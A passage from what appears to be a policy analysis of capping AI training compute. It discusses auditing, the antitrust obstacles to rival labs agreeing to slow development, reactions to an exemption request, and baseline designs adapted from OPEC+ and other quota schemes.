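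AI Futures Project thinks its proposed company auditors would probably be enough for a scheme within one country. They could read training logs and interview staff, which would help establish past as well as present use. International schemes would need stronger tools. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop these tools and build a fully verifiable data centre. Until then, a developer that expects a scheme should keep its old logs, since auditors can't recreate them later.

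### Whether rivals may agree to a cap

OPEC+ governments can agree to limit oil production, but American AI companies must obey the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, including bare limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. A safety justification is unlikely to save such an agreement. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

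Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A compute cap that gives each company a quota based on its past use would be close to the joint promise to slow down, and would look much like a cartel dividing a market.

Some lawyers think safety agreements could survive antitrust scrutiny. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. The law may then permit restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. But according to the same article, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they collaborated on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required.

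In his September essay on pacing AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked for government permission to coordinate. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

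The response to calls for an antitrust exemption was mostly hostile. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption. He thought the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules behind a waiver. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the companies could agree on compute quotas without one.

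The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, then in charge of its antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and that the department was considering new guidance. The department could also issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Neither guidance nor a letter would stop private lawsuits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to AI services had already filed a proposed class action against the four companies, claiming that they had agreed to slow development and made paid subscriptions less valuable.

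On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of several competition experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision, doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition. The companies' request had started a discussion about guidance, but a private agreement on compute quotas remained legally risky.

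If Congress imposed the cap, the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves, which would largely avoid the problem. In a voluntary scheme, an independent auditor should at least collect the monthly figures and keep them confidential. Mondaq lists training investment among the subjects competitors should be careful about discussing, and rivals could use one another's figures to work out when new models were coming.

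### Designs that could carry over

A fixed reference period like the one OPEC+ used in 2020 could work for training compute if it determined only each developer's share of the total. The year to June 2026 would be a reasonable choice. It ended before the pauses companies announced in August and September, and it is recent enough for auditors to find good records. But it becomes less suitable with every month of growth, so the scheme would have to start soon or choose a later year and correct for documented pauses.

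The rolling baselines used in electricity programmes would be a poor fit. Developers would have a reason to train more each month to raise the next month's cap, and a pause would soon lower it. Capacity baselines would protect a developer that left its chips idle but, as in OPEC+, would also reward overbuilding. There are too few leading developers to use control groups.

The combined formula for forest payments is more promising. With equal weight on a developer's own history and the group's average, A's baseline would be 87.5 and B's 95.8. Their caps would be 78.75 and 86.25. This halves the gap between them, and no one has to prove why A used less. If a newcomer with no history joined and the total stayed the same, the caps would be 65 for A, 72.5 for B and 27.5 for the newcomer. B would have to accept a larger cut, and the administrator would need to stop companies from registering subsidiaries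 to claim a newcomer's share.

Baseline protection is the easiest design to adopt now. A government could promise that a documented pause won't reduce a developer's share under any later cap, even before it decides how such a cap would work. The promise should cover only pauses that a developer reports to an independent auditor before they begin. The auditor should check whether the developer used its chips to generate training data during the pause, and whether it made up the missed training afterward. A developer can start keeping records of its pauses without an agreement with its rivals.
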